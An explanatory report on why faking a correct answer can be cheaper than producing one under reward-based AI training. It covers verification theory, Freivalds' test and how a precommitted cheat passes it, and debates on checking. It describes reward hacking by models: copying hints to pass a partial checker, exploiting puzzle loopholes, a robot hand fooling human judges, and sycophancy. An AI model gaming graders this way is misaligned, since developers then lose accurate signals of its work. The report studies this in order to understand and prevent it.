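# When Seeming Correct Is Cheaper Than Being Correct: Verification, Generation and What AI Training Rewards

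## Producing, checking and faking an answer: the basic terms

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers turn it into a useful assistant partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many questions, something scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores are meant to reflect whether the work is correct or helpful, but a wrong answer can also score well, and training then reinforces it as much as a right answer with the same score. Producing a wrong answer that scores well is very hard for a sudoku and very easy for a page of investment advice.

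A sudoku gives some digits of a nine-by-nine grid, and the solver has to fill in the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Zoltán Toroczkai of the University of Notre Dame estimated for the mathematics magazine Plus that blind trial and error on the best supercomputer of the day would take about 27 hours for an easy puzzle and about 10²⁷ seconds, more than two billion times the age of the universe, for a hard one. Toroczkai and Mária Ercsey-Ravasz have a much quicker method that always finds the solution. Checking a finished grid only requires going through the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes and making sure that the given digits are still in place. A properly made sudoku has exactly one solution, so any full grid that obeys the rules and keeps the given digits is that solution. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous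 Flow Language Models* (2026), which trains a model on sudokus among other puzzles, relies on this fact. Its checking program does not use the answer key, but a grid passes only if it matches the key.

Investment advice can be right in two senses. It can suit the client, or the investments can do well. An expert can judge suitability with a bit of work. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), a financial expert scored each stock from 0 to 3 by counting how many of an imaginary investor's three preferences it met. Performance is much harder to judge. According to the trade publication Advisor.ca, a fund manager who beats the benchmark by 2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 6%, needs a 36-year record before we can be 95% confident that this is more than luck. After T years the uncertainty in the average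 is 6/√T per cent, so 2% is twice that uncertainty only once √T reaches 6.

Most clients judge an adviser by the advice they read, long before 36 years have passed, which leaves a lot of room for presentation to affect their judgment. Takayanagi and colleagues had 64 people play investors and discuss stocks with AI advisers. In one part of the study, participants compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one. They trusted the extroverted one more and were more satisfied with it, although its advice was worse by the expert's standard. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 American adults advice with the same facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning, written in different styles. The version in the style of a certified planner beat the version in the style of an AI assistant on nine of ten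 ratings, including trust and overall quality, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. The experiment shows that style alone can change ratings, but because none of the advice was wrong, it doesn't show how readily people accept bad advice.

### Three costs and a ratio

The field has no settled names for the quantities in these two examples, so this report uses its own. A *grader* is whatever decides the reward, such as a person, a program, a suite of tests or another model. *Production difficulty* is the effort or skill needed to produce a correct answer. *Checking difficulty* is the effort or skill a grader needs to tell a correct answer from a wrong one. *Faking difficulty* is the effort or skill needed to produce a wrong answer that the grader accepts. The *difficulty ratio* is faking difficulty divided by production difficulty. When it is below one, faking is the easier way to earn the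 reward. For a sudoku with a complete check, the ratio is infinite because no wrong grid can pass. For investment advice judged by a layperson, it is presumably well below one, because a language model can write fluent, confident prose with almost no effort, while good advice takes effort or skill.

A model can fake an answer, in the sense used here, without intending to deceive. It may have picked up the habit of sounding sure because sounding sure scored well. Depending on the task, "effort or skill" might mean hours of a person's time, the amount of text a model has to work through, or the number of attempts before one succeeds. People usually can't put a number on the ratio, but it is often clear whether it is above or below one.

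The faking cost depends on both the task and its grader. Suppose a sudoku checker looked only at the top row. Any arrangement of nine different digits that respected the givens in that row would pass, even if the rest of the grid were nonsense. The puzzle would be as hard to solve as ever, but the ratio would drop from infinity to nearly zero. If the expert with the list of preferences graded the investment advice, faking would get harder. The checking cost matters because a grader who can't do the full check falls back on an easier one, and the faking cost then depends on that easier check.

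Most writing on the subject compares a different pair, producing an answer and checking it. Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. Sudokus are much easier to check than to solve, adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work either way, and a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes a moment to propose and years to test. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Researchers also use the term *generation-verification gap* for the difference in difficulty between producing a correct answer and recognising one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives the example of a model that does better when asked whether Paris is the capital of France than when asked what the capital is. The paper distinguishes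 factual gaps like this one from computational gaps, as with puzzles, and aesthetic gaps, as when a reader recognises great prose without being able to write it.

That comparison tells a developer whether good grading is affordable. It doesn't settle what the grader will in fact reward, and for that the faking cost has to come in. Another of Wei's examples shows the difference. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while any layperson can quickly see whether it works. True, so far as it goes: the layperson can see that pages load and pictures appear. A site that stored everyone's passwords in the open would look just the same. So a task can have an enormous gap between production and checking, on the usual reckoning, and still leave plenty of cheap ways to be wrong. Wei's law does guard against this, since one of its conditions is that verification track the quality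 of the solution as closely as possible. But that condition is carrying most of the weight, and whether it holds is a question about faking. (The technical name for a check that wrong answers cannot pass, or can pass only with small probability or at prohibitive cost, is a *sound* one.)

### How a model learns from reward

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarises the training loop as a simple cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating the process with the same questions. The sampled answers differ because the model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and draws from them. The adjustment is a *gradient step*, a small change to the model's numerical parameters that makes the rewarded answers more probable. In practice, "correct" means "accepted by the grader". Developers use two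 main kinds of grader, and each kind of training is named after the grader it uses.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the rewards come indirectly from people's judgements. As Lambert's RLHF Book describes, developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, the first model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the first model towards answers that score well. The method suits questions such as "Explain the concept of opportunity cost", which have no answer key but need a clear and complete answer. A wrong answer can score well if people tend to misjudge answers of that kind, or if the reward model predicts their judgement incorrectly.

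*Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a checking function. Lambert gives two examples. In the first, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20 and writes out its working, and a program extracts the final number and compares it with 77. In the second, the model is asked to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and a program tests whether the function returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. Developers now commonly use both RLHF and RLVR on the same model.

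*What Broke & Why* (2026) remarks that a program of this kind "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can", but adds that what the program measures must equal the goal. The Fibonacci tests show what can happen when it doesn't, since a function that simply returned 0, 1 and 55 for those three inputs would pass them all. Here the trick saves no effort because the correct function is only four lines long, but it would save a week if the correct function took a week to write. The same problem arises in mathematics, where Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a program that checks only the final number rewards a lucky guess with invented reasoning as much as a derivation.

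A wrong answer that the grader accepts and rewards is an *accepted error*. The term comes from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), which also describes a small experiment in which producing and faking an answer are easy to tell apart. A language model with half a billion parameters had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checking program looked only at the last two digits of the result, and every prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning. Producing the answer meant applying the rules to the whole sequence, and faking it meant copying the hint. After twenty rounds of training, the program accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The researchers had made faking easy by putting the fake answer in the prompt and by first training the model on demonstrations,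 three in ten of which were fakes. The experiment therefore shows that faking can almost entirely replace producing, but not how often this happens without such help.

*Reward hacking* is the broader term for gaining reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from across machine learning, including two well-known older ones. In the racing game CoastRunners, a boat learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. The score was accurate but measured the wrong thing. The other case involves human graders and is closer to the investment client's position. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people judge video clips of its attempts. The judges saw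 the scene from a single angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. To fix this, the researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. In the vocabulary above, they lowered the checking cost, which raised the faking cost.

### The claim and two doubts about it

The general claim is that when faking a correct answer is easier than producing one, training by reward tends to lead to a policy that seems correct but isn't. (A *policy* is the model viewed as a rule for choosing answers, with some probability for each.) Wang and colleagues make much the same claim in their survey of reward hacking research, writing that training pushes models into a grader's blind spots because high reward there is "computationally cheaper".

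*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers some evidence for the claim. It tested five models on three puzzles, Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the sliding 15-puzzle, each with deliberate loopholes and five levels of difficulty. For most models and puzzles, the model used a loophole more often as the puzzle got harder. This fits the claim, because a harder puzzle takes more effort to solve, which lowers the ratio of faking effort to solving effort if the loophole stays the same. But the study tested models that had already been trained, with ten games for each combination of model, puzzle and level. It doesn't show how training on harder puzzles would have changed their behavior.

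An obvious objection to this idea is that training does not penalize a long derivation or reward a bluff for being quick. According to Moya and colleagues, RLVR raises the probability that the grader accepts an answer, averaged over questions. That average counts correct answers and accepted errors equally and does not include effort. If effort matters, it must matter indirectly, most likely because training can reward only answers the model actually samples, and the model rarely samples answers that are hard to produce. How strong this effect is depends on the dynamics of training. Even then, effort may affect how fast a model learns more than what it ends up learning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) found that models took longer to exploit a more complicated loophole but ended up with a similar reward.

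Developers train one model on many tasks, and what it learns on one can carry over to others. Wang and colleagues review evidence that training on seemingly harmless shortcuts can teach a more general strategy, in which the model treats satisfying the grader as a separate problem from doing the task. Such a model might fake an answer even where doing the task honestly would take little effort. Presumably the reverse could also happen, and a model trained on thousands of problems where bluffing fails could bluff less when giving investment advice, where bluffing would have worked. In both cases, someone who knew only how much effort honest work and faking take on the current task would predict the wrong behaviour.

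## When checking an answer is easier than producing one

The idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one gets much of its authority from computer science, whose best-known open problem is P versus NP. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, explain this problem as the question of whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can also quickly find one. Much of modern encryption assumes that for certain problems it can't. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is practically impossible at the sizes encryption uses. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) notes that internet security depends on this difference in difficulty.

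"Quickly" here means in *polynomial time*. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³, as opposed to 2ⁿ. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. NP is the class of such questions for which every "yes" has a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, "Does this sudoku have a solution?", asked of grids of any size, is in NP because the filled-in grid is a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that can answer the question in polynomial time doesn't need a certificate. Nobody knows whether every question in NP is also in P.

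The definition requires a certificate only for "yes" answers. One filled-in grid shows that a sudoku has a solution, but to show that it has none you may have to rule out every possible grid. Similarly, outside mathematics, one crash is enough to show that a program has a bug, but nothing so simple shows that it has none.

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but the question was still open in late November 2026. That month Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) responded by raising his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. It had been 97% until the two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long certain NP problems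 must take. So some of these problems are easier than people thought, even if they turn out to lie outside P.

### A cheap check that is hard to fool

For matrix multiplication, we can count the steps needed to produce an answer and to check one. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, A and B, takes about n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. Someone could check a claimed product C by redoing the whole multiplication, but in 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster test. The checker tosses a coin n times to make a list r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the final list with C times r. Multiplying a table by a list takes about n² steps, and the test does this three times, so it takes about 3n² steps. If C is right, the two lists always match.

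If C is wrong, they agree at most half the time. Let D = AB − C be the table of errors, and suppose it has a nonzero entry d in row i and column j. C passes only if every entry of D times r is zero. The i-th of these entries is d × rⱼ plus terms that depend on the other coins. Once the other coins are flipped, those terms add up to a fixed number, and at most one of the two possible values of rⱼ can cancel it. Repeating the test k times with fresh coins takes time proportional to kn² and reduces the chance of missing an error to at most 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after twenty rounds.

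For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose someone writes 51 instead of 50. If the coins give (0, 1), the test compares (22, 50) with (22, 51) and catches the error. The test also catches the error with (1, 1), but misses it with (1, 0) and (0, 0).

A single round of the test can miss an error half the time, but a cheat gains little from this. Suppose the tables are 1,000 by 1,000, and the cheat computes 999 columns of the product properly and fills the last one with zeros. This saves a thousandth of the work and halves the chance of passing. Skipping ten columns saves a hundredth of the work and, barring coincidences, leaves about a one in a thousand chance of passing. A table of random numbers has practically no chance of passing unless all thousand coins come up zero. The wrong answers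 with an even chance of passing are almost right, and they take almost as much work to produce as the right one.

Until recently, it was unclear whether multiplying two matrices had to be much harder than checking the product. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that a long-standing conjecture held that matrices could be multiplied almost as fast as their entries can be written down. That would have taken little more than n² steps, about as many as Freivalds' test. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) was even more shocked that a proof of any such lower bound existed than by the number itself. The gap between producing and checking is therefore proven, though not huge. It grows like the fourth root of n, which is a factor of ten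 for n = 10,000, ignoring constants.

The test protects against cheating only if the coins are tossed after the answer is submitted. A cheat who knows r beforehand can compute A times B times r in about 2n² steps, put the result in a column where r has a 1, and fill the rest of C with zeros. In the example above, with r = (0, 1), a table with the rows (0, 22) and (0, 50) passes. The test still takes as long and catches honest mistakes just as well, since those don't depend on r. But faking an answer now takes about as much work as the test, rather than about as much as multiplying the matrices.

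### Whether checking is easier in general

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks people have drawn far too much from P versus NP. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. So, as Wentworth (2022) writes in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the conjecture that P ≠ NP implies only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". One commenter replied that the theory deserves a bit more credit. If we fix a question and allow any valid kind of evidence, checking can never be harder than solving, because the checker can always solve the problem and ignore the evidence. The conjecture adds that for some problems checking is feasible and solving isn't.

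Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops instead of running forever. This is trivial, since a blank program halts. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, was not convinced. He compared the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, so someone who receives a pile of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller one instead of buying a better ruler. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and gets an incomprehensible one can send it back. Christiano bases his intuition that checking is easier on everyday experience, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. The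 question is whether the tasks we want to delegate are also easier to check than to do.

A cleaner counterexample from the same discussion is the task of naming a number that is the product of exactly two primes. You can produce one by multiplying two primes, but as far as anyone knows, someone who sees only the product has to factor it to check the answer. Christiano's reply works here too, since the checker can ask for the two primes. Uncheckable answers do little harm if the checker can demand evidence and reject answers that come without it.

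It does more harm when the producer is an adversary. Wentworth replied that the check must then work for every input the adversary might choose, and that the adversary will look for cases that fool the person as well as the procedure. Sending back whatever looks doubtful doesn't protect against a convincing fake. Training by reward reinforces whatever passes the check, so it can act like an adversary even without any intent to deceive.

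Much of the exchange was about software security. Wentworth argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that existing software is secure. Christiano agreed for arbitrary software, saying that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to look everywhere. But once someone finds a flaw, others can usually confirm it quickly, if necessary by carrying out the attack. So an AI could search for flaws and people would only have to judge what it found (proposals for debate between models build on the same idea). Another commenter pointed out that you can fix one reported flaw after another and still have no reason to believe that none remain. As in NP, there is a certificate for the claim that the code has a flaw, but usually none for the claim that it is safe.

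Christiano asked for a clearer example: a vulnerability that people struggle to recognise even after someone has pointed it out. He had looked at entries to the underhanded C competition, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. Wentworth replied that nobody would expect to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. He cited the unreliability of juries as indirect evidence that people often can't tell which of two lawyers is right. Christiano's position is stronger, because if there are many flaws that nobody can confirm, there should also be flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and people can look for those. Juries are a poor substitute for a direct example, because jurors may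 also go wrong by misunderstanding or ignoring the legal criteria.

They also disagreed about how good a check needs to be. Wentworth said reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and that almost nobody would feel competent to do it if missing one carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either. He thought a "meaningful probability of being caught" was enough for both fraud and AI. This seems right for fraud, where getting caught can mean prison, but it is less clear for a model in training, which usually loses only the reward for that one answer.

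### Buying a refrigerator

Wentworth's stronger argument, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), is about household goods rather than uncomputability. Wentworth describes looking around the house at a keyboard, a carpet, a refrigerator and so on, and expects that a careful investigation of almost any of them would reveal a flaw that makes the owner's life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. The buyer doesn't notice the flaw, so it doesn't affect the sale, and the manufacturer has no reason to spend money on fixing it. Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate AI safety research to AI, and considers this the main source of disagreement with Christiano about how AI will go.

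In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth argued that most real-world problems lie outside NP. To put "which refrigerator is best for me, by my own long-term values?" in NP, you would have to write down a formal condition that the best refrigerator satisfies, and nobody knows how to do that. Even a mathematical proof that one model is best would be useless to a buyer who can't tell whether its assumptions about their values are correct. Another example is a product that works only if a hundred workers each do their part correctly. If it fails at launch, a worker who made one connector may never find out whether that connector caused the failure.

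One commenter objected that this misuses the theory. Counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula probably lies outside NP, but it is a mathematical problem, and anyone can describe a slow method for solving it. Choosing a refrigerator isn't a mathematical problem until somebody says what counts as a good one. That's correct, so P versus NP has no bearing on choosing a refrigerator. But this hardly helps the buyer, because a hard problem might still have a clever check, like Freivalds', but only if it is clearly defined.

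A better reply is that "checking is easier than producing" compares the effort of two tasks and doesn't imply that checking is easy. Few people could build a refrigerator, but most can tell whether it keeps milk cold, and finding out about its noise and power consumption is still far less work than building one. By this comparison, Christiano is right about nearly every household example. But Wentworth's manufacturer can still save money on whatever buyers don't look at. The manufacturer cares less about what buyers could find out with reasonable effort than about what they do find out before paying, which depends on whether they know what to ask. Both can therefore be right, since producing can take more effort than checking even when faking takes less than either.

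How often this happens is an empirical question. Wentworth called it very testable, but said that testing it would require studying many different products in depth. One commenter reported the opposite experience, that learning more about popular products mostly reveals clever ideas they hadn't appreciated. Christiano's everyday cases differ from Wentworth's in a way that may matter more than how often this happens. One can run experiments on a faulty graphics chip, but when the expertise lies mainly in knowing what to look for, as in much research, a layperson may miss what separates good work from bad.

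### Many acceptable answers

The sand pile also shows why producing can be easier than judging, even without an adversary. A sudoku solver has to find the one solution. If a task has many acceptable answers, the producer can choose one well inside the limits and use methods they understand, while the judge must rule on whatever arrives, including piles of 6.0000001 inches. Adding acceptable answers can make production easier without making borderline cases any clearer. It also makes it impractical for graders to compare each answer with a stored correct one, as they do for much of school mathematics.

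A common remedy is to restrict what people may submit. Many websites don't let users write raw HTML, the language of web pages, because it's hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. They offer a simpler notation, such as Markdown, that lets users do less damage. Similarly, to ensure that a program halts, one can accept only programs without loops or recursive calls. Such programs always halt, and it's quick to check that a program has neither. But this rule also excludes most useful programs, so it doesn't work for tasks that need one of them.

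### Verifier's law and its conditions

Wei's essay of July 2025 turns the comparison into a prediction about AI. In its boldest form, Wei's verifier's law predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. The ease of training depends on five properties:

1. People agree on what good solutions are.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
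4. The result of the check correlates as tightly as possible with quality.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, as opposed to just passing or failing them.

The reason is that a model learns most when it can take many gradient steps and each one carries a lot of information. Wei's favourite illustration is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One problem it worked on, finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one, has all five properties. Developers can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes competition mathematics trivial to grade, and with good test cases a grader doesn't have to read the code. Sometimes this work helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers makes it easier to check answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but someone still has to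 check the obscure ones.

As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, by Wei's account, benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. There is no comparison group of famous hard-to-check benchmarks that models failed to solve. The proofs of November 2026 are better evidence because they settled open problems that people cared about for their own sake, and the VP ≠ VNP proofs came with certificates from the proof checker Lean.

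Of the five properties, only the fourth concerns faking, and it guarantees less than it seems to, because a correlation depends on which answers go into it. If a cheat knew the twenty lists of coin tosses in Freivalds' test in advance, the test would still catch practically every mistake in honest attempts, and so show a high correlation there, but it would be worthless against answers made to pass it. A developer who measures the correlation before training measures it on the untrained model's answers, and training then changes those answers. The law is safe to rely on only if the fourth property holds for any answers that training might produce.

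### Measuring the gap in models

Researchers have also tested whether language models are better at judging answers than at giving them. Song and colleagues (2024) gave an early formal definition of this generation-verification gap in *Mind the Gap*. A model answers a set of questions and judges its own answers, and those it rates highly are given more weight. The gap is the average quality after this reweighting minus the average quality before. If a model is right 40% of the time and the answers it keeps are right 55% of the time, the gap is 15 percentage points. With some methods of judging, a version of the gap adjusted for how much room the model had to improve grew steadily with the computing power used in its initial training. Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia questions. More surprisingly, most of the models had no useful gap on sudoku either, and only the largest did.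 So a given model may be unable to check answers to a task even when they are easy to check in principle.

Davidson and colleagues separate factual gaps from computational and aesthetic ones partly because only factual gaps can be traced to particular training data. To trace them, they invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. The most troubling result came when the researchers changed the answers and trained the models on the new ones. The models then gave the new answers but still accepted the old ones, which nothing in the training data had marked as out of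 date.

The two studies measure different things, which is why this result seems to conflict with the lack of a gap on trivia. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, and a model that recalls a fact incorrectly may well do so again when it judges. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers from outside. They note that the choice of candidates matters a great deal, since it's much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London".

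They score a checker by the formula (1 − α) × (share of right answers accepted) + α × (share of wrong answers rejected), where α is the proportion of wrong answers among those it sees. When GPT 5.4 was asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. As a checker, it accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. With equal numbers of both, it scores 0.84, well above the 0.5 it managed when producing answers. But if only one answer in ten is wrong, the same checker scores about 0.81, while one that accepted everything would score 0.9. If a model in training has learned to fake most of its answers, α is close to one and the checker's score depends almost entirely on its rejection rate. Even 88% then overstates the protection, because training favours the 12% of wrong answers that the checker accepts.

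Smaller models made from larger ones would be cheaper graders. But in the same study, they kept more of the ability to accept correct statements than of the ability to reject incorrect ones, which graders need more. More reasoning didn't reliably help either, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

Sinha and colleagues (2025) found a case where models had more trouble refuting wrong answers than producing right ones. For *Can Language Models Falsify?* they collected incorrect programs that people had submitted to programming competitions, and asked models for an input on which each program would fail. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, could do this for fewer than 9% of the programs, even though its competition rating suggested that it could solve up to 48% of the problems from scratch. Later models are far stronger than o3-mini, so the numbers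 are dated, but the reason for the asymmetry probably still applies. A correct program can follow any approach that its writer understands, whereas refuting a wrong one means finding where somebody else's approach fails. Once someone has found a failing input, anyone can confirm it by running the program, just as Christiano said.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the gap matters for training. Developers can train a model directly on people's preferences between answers instead of using RLHF. RLHF first trains a reward model on those preferences, which can't add information about what people prefer, yet it usually gives better results. Swamy and colleagues suggest that this is because judging is simpler than writing. A simple judge is easy to learn from limited data, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are best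 according to some simple judge. The advantage of reinforcement learning disappeared when they closed the gap, either by limiting summaries to two words, which made writing about as easy as judging, or by rewarding overlap with a reference summary, which made judging about as hard as writing. If this explanation is right, the gap that makes reinforcement learning worthwhile also exposes it to faking, because it finds the policy that scores best under a simple judge, even where that judge is mistaken.

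### Soundness, completeness and the power of the prover

The theory of proof systems distinguishes two kinds of mistake that a single accuracy figure combines. In a proof system, a *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* that a statement is true. The system is *complete* if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement, at least with high probability. It is *sound* if no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with small probability. Freivalds' test is perfectly complete, since it never rejects a correct product, and its soundness error is at most 1/2ᵏ. Accepting only programs without loops is a perfectly sound test of halting, but a very incomplete one. A checker that accepts everything is complete but has no soundness.

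In these terms, Christiano's advice to send back anything incomprehensible gives up some completeness for soundness. That is sometimes worthwhile, because a grader used in training can reject some correct answers if enough others remain to reward. But the advice doesn't guard against wrong answers that don't look suspicious, which were the ones Wentworth worried about.

Under the strictest definition, soundness must hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Many practical systems are sound only against provers who can't do certain very long calculations. Cryptographers call these *arguments* to distinguish them from proofs. A typical one uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string. The prover writes out a long proof in a special redundant format, in which a proof of a false statement has errors in many places. The prover sends the verifier only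 the hash of this proof. The verifier then picks a few places at random, and the prover has to reveal those parts of the proof, together with data that let the verifier check them against the hash. As with Freivalds' coins, the prover must commit to an answer before learning where the verifier will look.

There are more possible texts than hashes, so some different texts must share a hash. A prover who could find two such texts could wait for the verifier's questions and then reveal whichever text suited. With a good 256-bit hash function, finding even one such pair by brute force takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible. So convincing arguments for false statements exist, and only the difficulty of finding one protects the verifier.

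Such protection can vanish without any change to the check. Digital signatures also rely on it, since verifying one is quick and forging one should take longer than anybody has. Basu and Sabin report that signatures could become open to forgery if somebody proved that P = NP and found a practical way to exploit it, and Aaronson expects some of the algorithms that AI discovers to break cryptosystems now in use. A human reader's check is also sound only against producers of limited skill. Cryptographers can at least estimate how much computing power it would take to cheat a hash function, but nobody has a comparable figure for how well a model must write before a reader stops noticing its mistakes.

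## How training by reward chooses between correct answers and accepted errors

A wrong answer that could fool the grader does no harm unless somebody produces it instead of a correct one. Whether a person with limited time does so depends on incentives, and there is a theory about this choice. The theory only partly applies to models, because ordinary training doesn't penalize them for effort.

### When a grader can make real work pay

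Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, imagine a grader who sees only certain features of a piece of work, and a worker with a fixed number of hours who wants the highest score. Each hour spent on an activity increases some of the features, and the grader chooses how to combine the features into a score. If some mix of activities can do at least as well on every feature as an hour of real work, in less than an hour, then no scoring rule can get the worker to do any real work, because switching to the quicker mix leaves time to raise the score further. If no mix can do this, some scoring rule makes real work the best use of all the worker's time, and a weighted sum of the features is enough.

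Let an hour of activity k add a(k,i) to feature i, and let j be the real work. The number that matters is the *substitutability* of the real work, which Kleinberg and Raghavan define as the smallest total y₁ + … + yₘ of non-negative hours such that the sum of yₖ × a(k,i) over all activities is at least a(j,i) for every feature i. It can't exceed one, since an hour of real work always matches itself. Below one, it is essentially the time needed to fake the whole job divided by the time needed to do it. Diminishing returns affect which weights work, but not whether any do.

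Suppose an hour of research adds 2 to a report's visible accuracy and 1 to its polish, while an hour of styling adds 4 to polish and nothing to accuracy. A grader who puts weight w on polish and 1 − w on accuracy gives an hour of research 2(1 − w) + w = 2 − w points and an hour of styling 4w points. Styling earns more points once w exceeds 0.4, so the grader can encourage research by keeping w below that.

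Now suppose an hour of styling also adds 3 to visible accuracy, perhaps because it includes inserting plausible references. Forty minutes of styling then matches an hour of research on visible accuracy and beats it on polish, so no weighting makes research score better unless the grader takes points off for polish. Scoring visible accuracy minus polish would give research 1 point an hour and styling −1. Kleinberg and Raghavan leave out rules like this because real work improves the features too. But developers who penalise long answers use such a rule, at the risk of rewarding answers that are too short.

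Their main example is a class with a test and homework. Say an hour of studying adds 2 to both marks, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark only, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark only. Each trick raises its own mark faster than studying does. But matching an hour of studying takes forty minutes of cheating and forty minutes of copying, so a teacher who weights the marks equally can still get students to study. If each trick added 5, the two together would take only 48 minutes, and no grading scheme would get students to study. Several checks can therefore protect a task even if each is easy to fool, when one honest answer passes them all but each requires a separate fake. Comparing the effort of faking and producing one feature at a time would miss this.

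According to Kleinberg and Raghavan, keeping the scoring rule secret doesn't help much, because people can work it out from the decisions. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to people who don't fully know the rule and only want a good chance of passing. A model in training is well placed to learn a secret rule, since it receives a decision on every answer.

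### The distortion index

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift effort from the ones that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply their model to AI. Workers' incentives are often hard to observe, but a reward model is a program, so a developer can calculate how much its score changes when some quality of an answer changes. Wang and Huang use this calculation to predict which qualities training will distort.

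Let wᵢ be the importance that the developer attaches to quality i, rᵢ the weight that the reward gives it, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, the degree to which the reward rather than the developer's real aims drives the model's behaviour. The *distortion index* of a quality is λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ), which is 1 − λ if the reward gives the quality no weight. Wang and Huang interpret an index above 1 as too much effort and an index below 1 as too little. For example, if raters can't tell uncomfortable truths from pleasant errors, the reward overweights pleasing the user, and the index predicts sycophancy. Models have been observed to be sycophantic, but this was known long before anyone calculated an index, so it is weak evidence for the index.

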